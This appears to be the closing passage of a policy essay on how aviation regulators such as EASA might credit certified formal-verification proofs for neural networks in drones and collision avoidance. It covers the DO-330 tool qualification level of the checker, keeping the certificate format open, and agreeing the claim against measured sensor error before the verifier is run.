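A company can avoid the conditional rule by leaving out the proof. Cofer worried in 2015 that "raising the bar" for formal methods tools would discourage companies from using them. If a certified proof earned no more credit than an ordinary test report, many companies would file only the test report. The authority should therefore reward certified proofs. It could waive qualification of the verifier and let certificates replace some of the stability tests. Under DO-330, replacing tests would raise the checker to TQL 4 for the most critical software, which is reasonable because the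 authority would be relying on it more heavily.

Companies would also need a way to use a verifier that cannot yet produce certificates. They could qualify the verifier itself, or submit its verdicts as supporting evidence without calling them proofs. This would keep useful results in the submission while making clear that nobody has independently checked them.

A premature standard could also lock in one certificate format. SAT solvers were able to go through several formats because the SAT competition could change its rules every year. Aviation standards last much longer, and the software standard DO-178C dates from 2011. A regulator should therefore specify what a certificate must establish and leave the format open, just as DO-178C sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them. The certificate should start from the network file that the company ships and cover the whole claim.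 The company should publish the format and name any outside solver that the checker relies on.

The conditional rule does not by itself stop companies from certifying claims that are easy to prove. If a drone's distance sensor can be wrong by 50 metres, a proof that allows for an error of only one metre is nearly worthless, however good its certificate. The authority and the company should use the safety assessment and the measured sensor errors to agree on the claim before the company runs the verifier. The authority should also count any part of the agreed domain without a certificate as unproved, so that a company gains nothing by certifying only the easy boxes.

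A conditional rule is the better choice for now, and EASA could include it in the guidance that accompanies its second proposal. If several companies then file certificates for collision-avoidance networks with only a few inputs, EASA would have the evidence to decide whether to require certificates for all such networks.
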